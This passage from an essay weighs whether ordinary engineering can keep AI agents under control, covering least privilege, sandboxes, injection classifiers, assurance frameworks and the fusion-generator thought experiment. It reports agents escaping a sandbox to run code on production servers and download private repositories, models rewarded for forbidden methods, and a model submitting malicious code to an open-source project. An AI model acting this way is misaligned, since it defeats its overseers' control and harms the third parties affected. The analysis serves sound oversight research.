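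Learned components can also add false alarms. In the tests in *Parallax* (2026), fixed rules blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. With a learned classifier switched on for every type of action, the system blocked 18, and the classifier was responsible for 14 of those. Trained on examples of prompt injection, it mistook ordinary emails and file changes for attacks. Agent-Sentry, which combines a classifier, fixed rules and a language model for unclear cases, had a lower rate of false alarms. It stopped 94.3% of successful injections but also about one harmless run in twenty, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

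### The case for ordinary engineering

The journalist Timothy B. Lee is more optimistic in his 2025 essay for Understanding AI, *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. Companies have always delegated work to people who might pursue their own goals, and they limit the damage by restricting access and reviewing work. Lee thinks the same methods should work for AI agents, and that some will work better.

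He found that approving an agent's actions one at a time didn't work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompted him for approval so often that he gave it blanket permission for many commands. He prefers the principle of least privilege, giving each agent access only to what its task requires. This is easier with agents than with employees because a company can start a new copy for every task, run it in its own sandbox and delete it if the result is bad.

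The agent's code then goes through the same checks as human code. Automated tests look for mistakes, an experienced developer reviews the change, and the company releases it to a small group of users first. A version control system keeps the old code so the company can go back to it. For other important decisions, an agent writes a proposal and people review it before anyone acts on it. If the proposal is for a factory that takes a year to build, a week of review adds little delay.

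Engineers have begun to apply this idea to agents that manage computer systems. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends pairing every tool that makes a change with one that only proposes it. Conventional software then applies the proposed changes and keeps a history, so that staff can reverse them.

OpenAI's experience in July 2026 contradicts Lee's claim that nobody needs to monitor an agent's actions closely once it is in a suitable sandbox. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents inside still escaped. Axios reports that they then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

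The comparison with employees also has limits. In one training run, some of OpenAI's models received rewards after using methods they weren't supposed to use, which can make the behaviour more common. Few employers accidentally train hundreds of workers to break rules, and workers can't pass a new technique to hundreds of colleagues within minutes.

Permissions set at the start of a task can also go out of date. Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois, quoted in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), argues that a long task can create new risks as the agent gains new abilities. He wants each such change to trigger a fresh assessment of which tools the agent may use and whether it should continue.

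Lee sounded more worried by August 2026, when he wrote in Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* that misbehaviour may become harder to detect and prevent as models get smarter.

His original argument still has a good defence, which is that OpenAI failed to do the ordinary engineering properly. Its sandboxes shared a service that had internet access, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of least privilege. Staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. Many of the models involved in this year's incidents also had their normal cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Human review worked in at least one case. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, and the project's owner spotted and rejected it.

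This reply explains much of what went wrong in July. But if a company with OpenAI's money and security staff didn't apply ordinary engineering well enough, many others won't either. Nian and colleagues report 617 security findings across six prominent open-source projects.

Lee also expected that programmers would have more time for code review once agents took over routine coding. That didn't happen at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before.

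Lee claimed that organisations would learn to use agents by trial and error, not that agents would cause no harm. This works only if somebody notices the errors and the early ones are survivable. It also takes time, and one reader of the essay objected that an army in combat may not have any. In the comments on Understanding AI, Lee conceded that this was one of the harder cases. He expects armed forces to let machines make some tactical decisions, sometimes with bad results, while people keep control of the larger ones.

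### The balance between engineering and AI

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that the right way to assure a system (to justify confidence that it is safe) depends mainly on how much of it is conventional engineering and how much is AI. This offers a way to judge where ordinary engineering will be enough. Both have long worked on systems whose failure could kill people.

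| Type of system | Example | How to assure it |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly conventional, with AI for some functions | Self-driving car | Treat the AI as untrusted and check it from outside while it runs |
| Built for one purpose that AI makes possible | Logistics system | Identify the possible harms, decide how reliable the system must be, and add several layers of checks |
| Mostly AI, with a thin layer of other software | A service built around a language model | Check it from outside, probably with more AI |
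| Almost entirely AI, for general use | Agent that does office work | Hard, because people often can't define a correct result |

As AI makes up more of a system, developers tend to move from using AI safely to trying to make the AI itself safe. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is the wrong direction. They describe aligning an opaque model as intractable, and want policymakers to require external monitoring, separation between parts of the system, and designs that fail safely.

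They concede that conventional software can't do all the external checking. For example, a self-driving car's guard may need AI to recognise a pedestrian. That AI should be a different kind from the one that drives the car, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

The proposal is more useful for designing systems than for measuring them, since it doesn't include a way to calculate the ratio. Counting lines of code would be misleading, because Lean's kernel of a few thousand lines can check millions of lines of proof. It would be more useful to estimate the share of harmful effects that would have to pass a conventional check. An airline agent with one tool for cancellations has to pass every cancellation through such a check, while an agent with an unrestricted shell can cause most harmful effects without one. A company can therefore raise this share by replacing the shell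 with a few narrow tools, without changing the model.

On this measure, conventional software can probably do most of the routine oversight of an agent with a narrow job. Hong and colleagues judged that it could enforce 74% of the requirements for such agents. For a general coding agent, it can limit what the agent can access and preserve evidence of what it did, but people or models have to judge most of the work.

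The dismissal of alignment seems too strong. External guards are much more likely to hold if the model tests them 100 times less often, and OpenAI's customer software and instructions could make roughly that much difference.

### Problems that people don't understand

The hardest objection applies to AI systems that solve problems beyond human understanding. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, johnswentworth imagines someone asking a future model to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The design works, and its owner publishes it. But the generator can easily be turned into a bomb, and nobody thought to ask about that.

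Conventional software might not have helped. Engineers might have used it to verify that the generator produces enough power, keeps radiation below a limit and costs less than $5,000. The design could pass all three checks because none of them tests for weapons risks.

The argument behind the example is that powerful AI is valuable mainly for problems too complicated for people, which are also the problems where people are least likely to know what could go wrong. A system is therefore unsafe if its safety depends on people asking the right questions. Allowing only reversible actions doesn't fix this, since nobody can take back published information.

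johnswentworth does see an advantage in safeguards that designers build in. Some table saws stop when the blade touches skin, so the user doesn't have to be careful every time. If each use of a dangerous tool carries a 1% chance of a serious oversight, the chance of at least one in 100 uses is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A built-in check replaces those 100 chances of error with one, which comes when the designer writes the check. Conventional software suits this well because it applies the same rule every time. But the designer of a check on an unfamiliar machine may not know what the danger is, whereas the saw's designer knew that blades cut fingers.

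A commenter on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* replied that people already manage systems they can't fully understand. Programmers use debuggers, which let them stop a program and inspect what it is doing, and type systems, which rule out whole classes of mistakes. Proof checkers are an even better example, because people only have to understand the statement being proved, which can be short even when it is about something extremely complicated.

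This is a strong reply to the claim that people can't check what they don't understand, but a weaker one to the fusion example, where the problem was that nobody asked the question. People can use a type system or a proof checker to answer a difficult question reliably, but only if somebody raises the question first.

The reader's further hope is that people learn from accidents, so that unforeseen dangers become rarer. If there were ten new kinds of danger in the first year and half as many in each year after that, the total would never exceed

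10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20

The sum stays small only if new kinds of danger appear more and more slowly. More capable models could make them appear faster. A bomb that anyone can build also leaves little chance to learn from accidents.

Another reader saw the scenario as a problem of dangerous technology spreading and thought the remedy was to restrict access to the model. Restrictions would keep the design away from people who want a bomb, but they wouldn't stop a careful, well-meaning user from publishing it without knowing what it can do.

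johnswentworth's own answer is that the AI has to judge whether its designs are safe, using its own understanding of what people want. People would then be relying on the model's judgement again, which conventional software was supposed to make unnecessary. A division of labour could reduce how much they rely on it. A model could list the ways in which a generator might be dangerous, and engineers could test each one with conventional simulations. A danger that the model wrongly included would cost some computing time. One that it left out, by mistake or on purpose, would never reach the simulation.
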